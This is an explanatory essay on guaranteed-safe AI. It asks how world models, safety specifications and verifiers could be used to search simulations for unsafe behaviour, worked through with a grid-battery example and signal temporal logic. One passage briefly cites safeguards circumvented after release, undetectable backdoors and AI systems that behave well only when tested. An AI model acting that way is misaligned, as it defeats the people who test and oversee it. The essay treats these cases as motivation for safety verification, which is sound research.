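# Using the world models, specifications and verifiers of guaranteed-safe AI to search for unsafe behaviour

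## Proof-gated AI and the idea of using its parts for testing

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals under which an AI system may act only once a program, the verifier, has shown that the system's behaviour meets a written safety specification. The verifier works on a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, the world model, so whatever it shows holds only relative to that model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass exceptionally rigorous safety certification, and argue that some AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety and should then meet a standard at least as strict.

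Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proofs of this kind are hard to get even for relatively simple programs, and neural networks bring difficulties of their own. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a British research programme to develop the approach. Its second version (Ammann, 2026) says that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. A developer who has a world model and a specification but no proof can still run the AI system inside the model and search for runs that end badly.

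The value of that fallback depends on what such a search can establish, both when it finds a failure and when it finds none. It also depends on whether the results would justify the work of building a world model and a specification, which the advocates want to build for use in proofs.

### A battery on a small grid

For example, an AI system might control the one large battery on an island grid with ten generators, deciding from moment to moment how much the battery charges or discharges. It has to keep the frequency, which is the same across the grid, within 0.5 Hz of the nominal 50 Hz, without knowing when the next generator will fail. When a generator fails, consumption exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. The battery can stop the fall by supplying power within a fraction of a second, but only if it has charge left.

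The task is easy to state, but a controller that learns to empty the battery every evening, when electricity is expensive, will look excellent until a generator fails at nine o'clock and the battery has no charge left to cover the loss. The task is also close to what the advocates have in mind, since Dalrymple lists real-time power dispatch, "especially complex with energy storage", among the applications he was considering for the programme.

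Dalrymple and colleagues give each part of a GS AI system a precise type, and the battery shows what the types mean.

The *policy* is the decision rule under test. It takes the history of observations and actions, plus the latest observation, and returns a probability distribution over actions. Here the observations are readings of frequency and charge, and an action is a number of megawatts in or out.

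The *world model* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. A single distribution is enough for events with known odds, such as the small random swings in demand. But nobody may be able to put odds on the failure of a particular generator, and in that case the model can list the possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. A verifier must then show that the policy copes with every possibility on the list, however unlikely it seems.

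The *safety specification* takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version for the battery, the number is 1 if the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz in every run the model allows, and 0 otherwise. A softer version would give the probability that the frequency stays in this band for a day, under the least favourable choices.

The *verifier* takes in the same pair and computes or estimates that number. Its output is a set of values, for instance the interval from 0.9999 to 1, and the whole arrangement counts as a GS AI system if this output lies within whatever range people have declared permissible. The definition also admits verifiers that never stop and go on improving their estimate. (The paper's footnote on these requires each later set to contain the earlier ones. That looks like a slip, since an improving estimate should narrow.)

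The paper's informal definition adds conditions that the types leave out. The specification should encode society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also be an over-approximation, meaning it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If a model of the grid meets this condition, a proof about all of the model's behaviour also holds for the real grid.

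### The gatekeeper

The gatekeeper is the arrangement that blocks the AI system from acting in the world until the verifier has approved it. In the workflow Dalrymple describes, advanced AI models draft the world model and the specification, and human auditors review every change. Another AI model searches for a certificate, a mathematical object that is easier to check than to find and whose validity implies that the specification holds. A small, formally verified proof checker then examines the certificate, and the AI system goes into service only if the check succeeds. This way, nobody has to trust the model that found the certificate or understand the neural network inside the policy.

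An operator can have the verifier approve the policy once, before deployment, or approve each output while the system runs. Dalrymple cites an existing design for the second case, the black-box simplex architecture. Before each action, the verifier must certify that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If it can't, or runs out of time, the backup takes over. For the battery, the backup might be a fixed rule that discharges in proportion to the drop in frequency. Such a rule earns less money than a clever policy but is much easier to analyse.

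Operators can also shorten the period that each approval covers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. It should be easier to prove that the battery policy is safe for the next ten minutes than for a year.

All of this depends on the certificate. Without one, the gatekeeper has nothing to check, and the developer is left with a policy, a world model and a specification.

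### Why the authors distrust testing

Current practice, as Dalrymple sums it up, is to put a finite set of questions to a model, sample its answers, estimate how often they are unsafe, and release the model if the rate is low enough. He would prefer a statement of this form:

$$\forall C \in I:\quad P(\text{the trajectory is unsafe} \mid C) \le p$$

Here $I$ is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions and $p$ is the tolerated risk. The formula begins with "for all", so it must hold for every member of $I$, and no finite list of tests can check them all one at a time.

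Dalrymple and colleagues support this with examples. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker can give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A system might recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well only when they are present. If an autonomous car covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. But other drivers may get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, and the estimate may no longer hold.

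These cases count against testing in different ways. The backdoor shows a gap in coverage, because the bad input existed all along and nobody tried it. With the aggressive drivers, the world changed, and a proof about a model of the earlier, polite drivers would have failed just as badly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, grants that every guarantee concerns a model and that no model is perfect. It replies that a model can be conservative without being exact, and that a monitor can compare incoming data with the model's predictions and hand control to a backup when they diverge. So a proof closes the gap in coverage, but the model can still differ from the world. The model's assumptions are at least written down, so others can dispute them.

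### All traces against one trace

The gap in coverage has a simple logical form. Call the record of one simulated run a trace, and write $\mathrm{Tr}(\pi, m)$ for the set of all traces that policy $\pi$ can produce in world model $m$. For the battery, a trace $\tau$ is good if its frequency $f_\tau(t)$ satisfies $|f_\tau(t) - 50| \le 0.5$ at every moment $t$ of the day. *Verification* is the attempt to establish

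$$\forall \tau \in \mathrm{Tr}(\pi, m):\ \tau \text{ is good.}$$

*Falsification* is the search for a counterexample, that is, for evidence that

$$\exists \tau \in \mathrm{Tr}(\pi, m):\ \tau \text{ is not good.}$$

Each statement is the negation of the other, so a single run in which the frequency reaches 49.4 Hz refutes the safety claim about the model. A thousand safe runs would prove the claim only if the model had no other possible runs.

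Simulating every case quickly becomes impractical. If the island's demand is fixed for one day, the battery's initial charge is rounded to whole percentages, and one of the ten generators fails at some whole second of the day, there are 101 × 10 × 86,400 cases, or about 87 million. A simulator that completes a thousand runs a second can get through them in about a day. If a second generator fails at a different second, there are about 34 trillion cases, and the same simulator needs more than a thousand years. Those runs would still leave out an initial charge of 62.5 per cent, or a generator failure between two whole seconds. A proof can cover all these cases together because it reasons about sets of states rather than checking each one.

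One bad run does not always refute a GS AI specification, because these specifications are often about probabilities. Dalrymple gives the example of requiring that, with probability above 0.9999, an AI controller harms nobody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. One harmful run is compatible with that requirement. To refute it, a searcher has to find conditions under which harm occurs more often than one time in ten thousand, and show that the rate is that high. Dalrymple accordingly describes the counterexamples a verifier might return as whole regions of outside conditions with a non-trivial probability. The hard limit on the battery's frequency is not probabilistic, so one trace that violates it is enough.

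The page accompanying *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist* (2026), a conference talk on formal methods, contrasts "breadth" with "fidelity". Checking a formal specification covers every trace of an abstraction of the system, while testing covers only a sample of traces but runs the real software. A search inside a GS AI world model samples the traces of an abstraction, so it seems to have neither advantage, but it does have practical ones. An engineer can black out the simulated island a million times without harming the islanders, start each run from any state, and let a program judge the outcome.

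### The verifier ladder

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by how much safety each would provide if it worked, rather than drawing a single line between testing and proof.

| Level | What the verifier does | What that could mean for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | The operator takes the vendor's word |
| 1 | Runs ad-hoc tests | An engineer tries a few generator failures by hand |
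| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests | Every candidate policy faces the same fifty failures |
| 3 | Fills test templates at random | "Generator *g* fails at time *t*", with random *g* and *t* |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: uses each response to choose the next input | The search moves towards failures that pushed the frequency lower |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: also looks at the system's internal states | The search tries to activate parts of the neural network that earlier runs left idle |
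| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input, given unlimited time | No sequence of failures stays out of reach for ever |
| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6 | The search tries the likeliest trouble first and would reach the rest in the end |
| 8 | Adds a bound on coverage after a finite time | After an hour, the tool reports how much it has not yet covered |
| 9 | Gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | "The frequency leaves the band with probability at most *p*" |
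| 10 | Gives such a bound with a proof short enough for people to read | A grid engineer can follow the argument herself |

Levels 1 to 7 are all testing and search. Level 8 still searches, but it comes with a formula for what remains. The verifier doesn't put a trustworthy upper bound on the risk itself until level 9. According to the paper, level 9 is good enough for formal proofs because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people need to understand only the checker.

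Dalrymple and colleagues ask for level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees, so the fallback falls short of their standard. However, their definition of GS AI also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", which levels 6 and 7 provide, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise counts convergence in the limit as a guarantee, though a weaker one. The same paper explains that the estimate may be wrong at any given moment because the search has missed an entire region where failures occur. Under this definition, a good enough search program could make the battery policy "guaranteed safe". But an operator who has to decide tonight whether to connect the battery gets no usable number from it, so the stricter standard is the fairer one for judging the fallback.

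Level 8 is a somewhat odd member of the upper group. The defence places sound bounds on probability at levels 8 and 9, but for level 8 the original paper offers only a measure of how much of the state space the search has covered. Coverage and probability can differ greatly. A tool that has covered 99.9 per cent of the island's possible states may have missed exactly the states in which two generators fail while the battery is empty.

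The scale also ranks verifiers by their guarantees, and so mainly by how much assurance they give when they find no violation. But a counterexample is equally conclusive at every level, at least within the model. If an engineer at level 1 happens to find a run that drops to 49.4 Hz, she has refuted the hard limit as conclusively as any theorem prover could. Moving up to level 7 would only improve her chances of finding such a run. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend investing along the whole spectrum, in cheap evaluations as well as in proofs, because nobody knows when AI systems will reach dangerous levels of capability. Dalrymple's programme design also has its software return counterexamples when a proof turns out to be invalid.

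The paper also has separate scales for the other two parts, world models and specifications. Informal red-teaming of a chatbot, where skilled people try to provoke bad answers and judge them by eye, ranks near the bottom of all three scales. The fallback ranks lower than a full proof would only on the verifier scale. It keeps an explicit model that experts can audit and a specification that a machine can evaluate, so it might find failures that ordinary testing misses. A developer who gives up on proof therefore avoids only the work of proving, and still has to build the model and write the specification.

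## The world model as a simulator

A search program has to run the world model thousands or millions of times, whereas a verifier can analyse the model without running it. A model written for proofs often lacks things needed to run it.

### From equations to runs

To keep the battery example simple, we assume that each of the island's ten generators supplies 10 MW, that the battery can supply up to 20 MW, and that a 10 MW shortfall lowers the frequency by 0.625 Hz per second.

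Each run of a simulator needs a starting state with one definite value for the battery's charge, the frequency and the output of each generator. The laws of physics don't supply these values. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a molecule that may be toxic. Even a perfect physical theory cannot determine whether it is toxic without facts about human cells. A proof, by contrast, may assume only that the battery starts the day with some charge between 0 and 100 per cent, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accordingly denies that such guarantees depend on complete data about initial conditions.

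A run also needs a rule for every choice the model leaves open. For example, if the model only lists the generators that might fail, the rule must determine whether one fails at a given point in the run and, if so, which one.

A long time step can also hide a violation, because the frequency changes continuously but a simulator computes it only at intervals. Suppose a generator fails, and the battery takes 0.85 seconds to react and then supplies its full 20 MW. The frequency dips to 49.47 Hz, which is outside the permitted band, but by the next whole second it is back at 49.56 Hz. A simulator that records the frequency once a second would miss the violation.

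Finally, the model has to be fast. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared two ways of planning ahead in a toy simulation of a software project. One used code that a language model had written and that reproduced the simulation exactly. The other asked a language model to predict each next state. Planning a 12-step episode took 0.03 seconds with the code and 86 seconds with the language model. At those speeds, a million episodes would take about eight hours with the code and nearly three years with the language model. The slow method was also useless: its plans scored 0.0, against 7.5 for the code and 3.8 for random actions. (Some of that zero may come from replies that the program could not parse and treated as steps in which nothing happened.)

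### Over-approximation and under-approximation

Let $R$ be the set of traces that policy $\pi$ can produce on the real grid, described in the same terms as the traces of model $m$. The model is an over-approximation if $R \subseteq \mathrm{Tr}(\pi, m)$, in which case a proof that all the model's traces are safe also holds for the real grid. It is an under-approximation if $\mathrm{Tr}(\pi, m) \subseteq R$, in which case any unsafe trace found in the model can also occur on the real grid.

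| Model | A proof that every trace is good | A counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | Holds for the real system | May be spurious |
| Under-approximation | May not hold for the real system | Can happen in the real system |

A *spurious* counterexample is a violation that the model allows but the real system cannot produce. Suppose the grid model requires only that demand lies between 60 and 100 MW at every moment. That may be enough for a proof about overcharging the battery, but it also lets demand jump by 40 MW in an instant. The battery can cover only half that gap, so the frequency leaves the band whatever the battery does. A search for frequency violations will soon find this jump and could report it in thousands of counterexamples, from which the engineer learns nothing about the policy.

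An example of an under-approximation is a simulator that responds exactly as the real grid does but includes only the demand curves and generator failures of the past ten years. Any failure of a policy in this simulator could also happen on the real grid, but a policy that never fails in it may still fail under conditions that didn't occur in those ten years.

A model built for proof is not necessarily good for testing. When its builders are unsure whether something can happen, the safe choice is to allow it. This does no harm if the proof succeeds. But if the proof fails, a developer who turns to search instead has a model with many implausible ways to fail, and a good search program will probably find those first because they are the easiest.

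Many practical simulators are neither kind of approximation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The developers found the contact between the ball and the soft rubber hardest to model, and approximated it with three extra springs. The robot beats most humans, but nobody has certified how far the springs deviate from real rubber. Neither proofs nor counterexamples from a model like this are certain to hold in reality, so someone has to measure how well the simulation agrees with it.

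Testers can make a loose model more useful by bounding disturbances. If demand on the island never changes by more than 1 MW per second, adding that limit removes impossible jumps but keeps all the real behaviour, so the model is still an over-approximation. But if a broken cable can cut off a village and remove 5 MW at once, the limit excludes a real danger, and proofs about the model are no longer guaranteed to hold for the real system. A developer may therefore have to maintain a loose version for the verifier and a tight one for the search.

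Another repair is to replay each counterexample in a more detailed simulator of the grid. The engineer saves the starting charge, the demand curve and the failure times, then runs the policy against them again. The detailed simulator may be far too slow for a million runs, but it is fast enough for fifty. If the frequency stays in the band this time, the counterexample was probably spurious, and the engineer can use it to refine the simpler model. The engineer could still dismiss a real failure, since the detailed simulator has omissions of its own.

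The engineer can also weight counterexamples by how plausible they are, but this requires probabilities, which a nondeterministic model deliberately leaves out.

### Generator failures as chance and as an opponent

One example is a battery policy for 18:00 to 22:00. When a generator fails, standby plant needs 15 minutes to replace it, so the battery has to supply 10 MW for that time, or 2.5 MWh. The policy keeps exactly this much in reserve, sells the rest and does not recharge until 22:30. One failure in the evening is harmless, but after another the battery runs out, and the frequency leaves the band within a second.

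Suppose first that failures are a random process, in which each generator fails independently about once every 1,000 hours. The probability that a given generator fails during the four hours is $q = 1 - e^{-0.004} \approx 0.004$, and

$$P(\text{two or more failures}) = 1 - (1-q)^{10} - 10\,q\,(1-q)^9 \approx 0.0007.$$

That is about one evening in 1,400, or once in four years. A simulator that draws failures at random needs about 1,400 runs on average to produce a violation, and with many more runs it can estimate the rate. If the policy keeps 5 MWh in reserve instead, a violation requires three failures, and the average rises to more than 130,000 runs.

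Now suppose that the failures are nondeterministic. At each second, either nothing happens or one of the running generators fails. The search program chooses which, so the open choices become the moves of an opponent. Call the opponent's strategy $\sigma$. It picks a possibility at each step after seeing everything that has happened so far. Small swings in demand can stay random. The quantity of interest is then the worst case over all strategies:

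$$p_{\max}(\pi) = \sup_{\sigma} P(\text{the frequency leaves the band} \mid \pi, \sigma)$$

Without further limits, the opponent switches off all ten generators at 18:00 and defeats every policy, so $p_{\max}$ is always 1. The engineer therefore has to cap the number of failures. The policy with 2.5 MWh in reserve survives a cap of one, but with a cap of two it fails on the first run in which the opponent uses both failures. The policy with the larger reserve survives a cap of two and fails at three. The opponent finds these violations at once, however rare they are in reality. The engineer learns that two failures are enough to defeat the smaller reserve, but has to find out elsewhere how often two failures happen.

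An opponent can also exploit coincidences that would almost never happen by chance. If another policy lets the battery run empty for one second each day, the opponent will wait for that second and then switch off a generator. In the random process, a failure falls within that second about once in a thousand years.

The random process can also mislead by understating the failure rate, because it assumes that generators fail independently. If a storm knocks out two generators on one evening in 500, the original policy's failure rate is nearly four times the calculated one. The opponent's result doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

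Plausibility weights combine the two approaches. The search still controls the failures, but it looks for the violation with the highest probability under the random process. A policy that fails one evening in 1,400 therefore ranks far above one that fails once in a thousand years. The weights are only as accurate as the random process, so they would understate the danger from storms.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose nondeterminism for modelling people. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, so the world model would give each person a set of possible behaviours. A search program that chooses from these sets could have every islander switch on a kettle the moment a generator fails. The British programme that Dalrymple set up aims for a modelling language that covers deterministic, random and nondeterministic dynamics, which would let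 a tester decide which parts of the model to treat as random.

### What each level of world model offers a tester

The GS AI paper's scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. The best levels for testing lie in the middle.

| Level | World model | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system itself | Try the policy on recorded data or in the real world |
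| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Run it often, without being able to read why a run went wrong |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models that people have made | Draw a different model for each batch of runs and see which failures recur |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Estimate failure rates and trace each failure to a written assumption |
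| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Look for violations, then check whether each is spurious |
| 5 | None: the specification must hold in every possible world | Feed the policy arbitrary inputs |

A learned simulator (Level 1) needs no modelling by hand, but it tends to be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is where a search for failures leads. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) tests a learned model that predicts how actions change situations described in text. On new problems in domains it had trained on, the model's top five candidates included the correct next state for 54.6 per cent of steps, compared with 6.6 per cent in new domains, which is close to chance.

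Jie Zou, a researcher at the University of York, points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026) that a model can accurately predict what usually happens and still be wrong about what would happen if conditions changed. In the island's records, the old battery always discharged when the frequency was falling. A simulator trained on those records might treat the discharging as the cause of the fall, and its predictions for any new policy would then be wrong. Causal models, at levels 2 and 3, are designed to avoid this mistake.

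At level 4, a simplified model is a "sound abstraction" if, whenever the detailed physics can move from one state to another in one step, the model can move between the simplified versions of those states. Such a model is an over-approximation, which makes it excellent for proofs, but its counterexamples need checking because the detailed physics may not allow them.

Level 5 suits specifications that don't mention the surroundings, such as "the controller never requests more than 20 MW". A tester can check that with arbitrary inputs and no simulator. The limit on frequency could never hold at level 5, since in some possible world all the generators fail. The paper places models that engineers build by hand at level 4 or 5, though by its own definitions most of them seem to belong at level 3.

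### Scenic, a language for scenarios

A tester can combine chance, limits and search in one model by writing it in a probabilistic programming language, whose programs describe distributions rather than single results. The GS AI paper names one such language, Scenic, as a way to model the surroundings of autonomous vehicles. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) starts from the difficulty of producing sensible test cases. If a program places twelve cars uniformly at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap. A Scenic program of about 20 lines can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic instead.

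A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes and over what the cars and people in them do. The line `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` puts a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the viewer and up to 10 metres to either side. A program can also include hard and soft requirements. Scenic discards any scene or run that breaks a hard requirement, while a soft requirement must hold with at least a stated probability. Some hard requirements apply by default, such as the rule that objects may not intersect. Hard requirements serve the same purpose as the bounds on the island's demand. At each time step, Scenic collects every agent's action, passes the actions to a simulator and reads back the new state.

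Scenic samples an ordinary parameter from a fixed distribution, but an *external parameter* gets its value from another tool, usually VerifAI, which searches for violations of a specification. The author of a Scenic program chooses which parameters are external and can give them an initial distribution, which VerifAI then shifts towards values that tend to cause failures. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) describes a loop in which VerifAI picks a concrete scenario, runs it, checks the trace against the specification and uses the outcome to choose the next one. In a Scenic-like model of the island, demand could be an ordinary parameter and the failure times external ones.

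*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that because Scenic has formal semantics, a Scenic program is a precisely defined model of the system's environment. The program defines which situations arise, but the physics comes from the attached simulator, which may be a huge program that nobody has verified. Scenic does make replay easier, because the same driving scenario runs unchanged in different simulators, including CARLA and LGSVL. The language is still in use. *ScenicRules* (2026) builds a driving benchmark on it, with quantities such as target speed and braking force given as ranges.

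A written range also sets a limit on the test. If the program says 20 to 40 metres, no search will ever try 15.

### World models written by AI

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program when the environment is too complex to model by hand. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges, and researchers have since measured it, mostly on games.

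Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten games and records of five matches per game. For each game, Gemini had to write a Python program that computes the legal moves, the next state and the score. The researchers turned every recorded move into automatic tests and sent the errors back to Gemini until the program passed every test or the budget ran out. They then checked the programs on 10,000 moves from new matches.

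For the five games without hidden information, such as Connect Four and backgammon, the programs were correct. For the five with hidden information, accuracy on new moves was 100 per cent for Quadranto, 99.8 for Leduc poker, 98.3 for Bargaining, 98.1 for Hand of war and about 75 for gin rummy (79 in the paper's text, 75 in its results table). The researchers blame the game's long scoring procedure, which the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to capture even after 500 attempts. That model is now well over a year old, so newer ones might do better.

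Even a simulator with 98 per cent accuracy can often go wrong over a long run, because errors accumulate. If the errors in the Hand of war program were spread evenly, a match of 50 moves would contain at least one about 60 per cent of the time. The program had these errors even though it had passed every test on the matches it was built from.

All the functions in these programs are deterministic, and randomness enters only through the moves of an extra "chance player" who deals the cards or rolls the dice. A tester can turn chance into an opponent simply by letting the search program make those moves. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that code runs are exactly reproducible, so a counterexample will reappear each time, although someone has to generate new code for each environment. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) notes that when a run goes wrong, people can inspect and revise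 the rule responsible, whereas they would have to retrain a neural simulator.

A world model can score highly on random tests and still contain an error that matters. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) adds a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decides only 2.5 per cent of randomly played games but about half of competently played ones. A world model without this rule agreed with the modified game on every sampled move and was right about more than 98 per cent of the states that a planning program visited. But a planner that relied on it won only 40.4 per cent of its games, compared with the 49.5 per cent expected in an equal match.

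If a rule comes into play in a fraction $r$ of random games, then $N$ independent random games all miss it with probability $(1-r)^N$. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the harm that the missing rule does:

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1 - r)^N$$

With $r = 0.025$, a check of 20 games misses the rule 60 per cent of the time, and a check of 100 games misses it 8 per cent of the time. The win rate dropped by about 0.09 here. He measured this drop partly with a hand-built stand-in for the AI-written model, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the pattern.

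More data did not fix the problem. The language models he tested, from the GPT-5 family, reliably translated the rules they received into code but did not infer the missing rule from examples. Better-chosen data did help in a second game, which he designed to fool random checks. There, replacing one of 2,000 randomly played matches with one played by a trusted planner exposed the faulty world model.

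A search for violations steers towards rare situations that matter. Suppose the written description of the island leaves out a relay that disconnects a generator whenever the frequency drops below 49.6 Hz. A language model writing a simulator from that description would probably leave the relay out too, and the simulator could still match years of ordinary records perfectly. A search would then miss every blackout that the relay causes. If the description left out an automatic safeguard instead, the search would report blackouts that can't happen. So it makes sense to check an AI-written model on the runs that the search visits as well as on typical days.

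A real grid is also harder to model than a board game, because its randomness is continuous. According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), the earlier system WorldCoder assumes a deterministic environment. Two others, PoE and OneLife, handle probabilities only as choices among a limited number of code fragments, and nobody had tested them in complex random environments.

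## The safety specification as a scoring rule

A simulator that completes a thousand runs a second produces a million traces in about 17 minutes. Nobody can read that many, so a program picks out the bad ones by evaluating the safety specification on each trace.

The simplest such program returns pass or fail. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) describes how test engineers in the car industry can draw a requirement as a diagram in Simulink, a modelling tool they already know. The diagram takes signals from the simulated car and outputs 1 while the car meets the requirement and 0 when it doesn't. It runs alongside the simulation, so the result is ready when the run ends.

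A verdict doesn't show how close a run came to failing. On the island, a day when the frequency strays from 50 Hz by at most 0.1 Hz passes, and so does a day when it strays by as much as 0.46 Hz. Engineers can tell these days apart by writing the rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Each STL formula comes with a way to compute a number, called the *robustness*, from a trace. A positive number means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative number means that the trace violates it. If the number is zero, the trace could do either.

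### Computing robustness

Fainekos and Pappas, then at the University of Pennsylvania, defined robustness for a closely related logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, did so for STL. The standard definition needs only subtraction, minimum and maximum. Write $\rho(\varphi, t)$ for the robustness of formula $\varphi$ at time $t$ of a trace:

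$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(x \ge c,\ t) &= x(t) - c \\
\rho(\varphi \text{ and } \psi,\ t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi, t),\ \rho(\psi, t)\big) \\
\rho(\text{always}_{[a,b]}\ \varphi,\ t) &= \min_{s \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, s) \\
\rho(\text{eventually}_{[a,b]}\ \varphi,\ t) &= \max_{s \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, s) \\
\rho(\text{if } \varphi \text{ then } \psi,\ t) &= \max\big(-\rho(\varphi, t),\ \rho(\psi, t)\big)
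\end{aligned}
$$

The score for a threshold is the distance to the limit. An "and" takes the lower of its two parts' scores. "Always" is an "and" over every moment, so it takes the lowest score, while "eventually" needs only one good moment, so it takes the highest. "If φ then ψ" holds whenever φ is false or ψ is true, so it takes the larger of the score for ψ and the score for "not φ", which is the score for φ with its sign flipped. The score of the whole trace is the specification's score at time 0.

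The island's frequency limit combines two thresholds, $f \ge 49.5$ and $f \le 50.5$. They score $f - 49.5$ and $50.5 - f$, and the smaller of these is always $0.5 - |f - 50|$. "Always" then takes the minimum over the day:

$$\rho = \min_{t}\ \big(0.5 - |f(t) - 50|\big)$$

If the largest deviation of the day is 0.46 Hz, the trace scores 0.04. If it is 0.58 Hz, the trace scores −0.08 and is a counterexample. A search program can use differences in score to decide which run to vary next.

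Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a signal satisfies a formula with a given robustness score, any signal that always stays within that score of it also satisfies the formula. A score of 0.04 therefore means that errors of less than 0.04 Hz in the simulated frequency could not change the verdict, provided the simulator recorded the worst moment. In the earlier example, a simulator that recorded once a second missed the dip, so it would give a score of +0.06 when the true score is −0.03.

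*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a similar case from a standard set of test problems. A simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 during the first 20 seconds. One run peaks at 119.6 in that time and scores about 0.4, and another reaches 120.2 and scores about −0.2. In the first run, the car exceeds 120 shortly after the 20 seconds end, when the rule no longer applies.

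The value that a GS AI specification returns for a hard limit depends only on the signs of these scores. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to have a highest value so that a system can satisfy one completely, which reduces the pressure to optimise further. Robustness often has no maximum. It is a good guide for a search, but a policy trained to maximise it might keep storing charge long after the grid was safe enough.

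### A rule about recovery

Suppose the engineer adds a second rule: after a generator loss, stored energy must recover above 20 per cent within 300 seconds. With $c$ for the charge in per cent, it reads

$$\text{always}\,\big(\text{if loss then eventually}_{[0,300]}\ c > 20\big).$$

A loss either happens or doesn't, so there is no margin to measure. By one convention, "loss" has a robustness of $+\infty$ at the moment a generator fails and $-\infty$ at every other moment. The "if…then" therefore scores $+\infty$ whenever nothing fails. At a failure, it scores the highest charge in the next 300 seconds, minus 20. If that charge is 26 per cent, the rule scores 6.

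On a day without failures, every moment scores $+\infty$, and so does the whole trace, even if the battery was empty all day. Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction, and it can badly distort test results. At the failure rate assumed earlier, about 79 per cent of randomly drawn days have no failure. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 simulated days pass. Only about 213 of them tested the rule, and the policy broke it on 10 of those, or nearly 5 per cent. It makes sense to report how many runs contained a failure, or to put one into every run. The second option also helps the search, because runs that all score $+\infty$ give it no direction.

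Most specifications in industry take this form, naming a trigger and the countermeasure that must follow it, according to *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019).

The simulator should keep running for at least 300 seconds after the last failure, because stopping earlier can give the wrong score. If the run stops 100 seconds after a failure, the usual definition takes the maximum over those 100 seconds, so a policy that would have recovered after 200 seconds gets a negative score. If the whole window lies beyond the end of the run, "eventually" takes the maximum of an empty set, which is $-\infty$ by convention, while "always" scores $+\infty$.

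### Hertz and percentages

Joining the two rules with "and" means taking the minimum of their scores, although one is in hertz and the other in percentage points. Suppose the frequency rule scores 0.04 and the recovery rule scores 6. The combined score is 0.04, and it stays at 0.04 if the battery's margin shrinks from 6 points to 1, so the search program can't use it to detect that the battery is running low. If the engineer records frequency in millihertz instead, the frequency margin becomes 40. The combined score then changes with the battery's margin, and the frequency can worsen without affecting it.

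The units don't affect the sign of the score, so a counterexample in hertz is also one in millihertz, but they do affect how counterexamples rank. A charge of 19 per cent at the deadline scores −1 and a fall in frequency to 49 Hz scores −0.5, so taking the minimum ranks a slightly low battery as worse than a dangerous dip in frequency.

Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. Their example is a car that must be going faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute. The "if…then" takes the maximum of two margins, one in the thousands and the other in the tens, so the larger can mask the smaller. They doubt that any fixed replacement for minimum and maximum would solve the problem, and instead let a learning algorithm choose which part of the formula to attack. An engineer could also divide each margin by a typical size, say 0.5 Hz and 20 percentage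 points of charge. But choosing those sizes means deciding how much charge should count the same as one hertz, which the rules don't specify.

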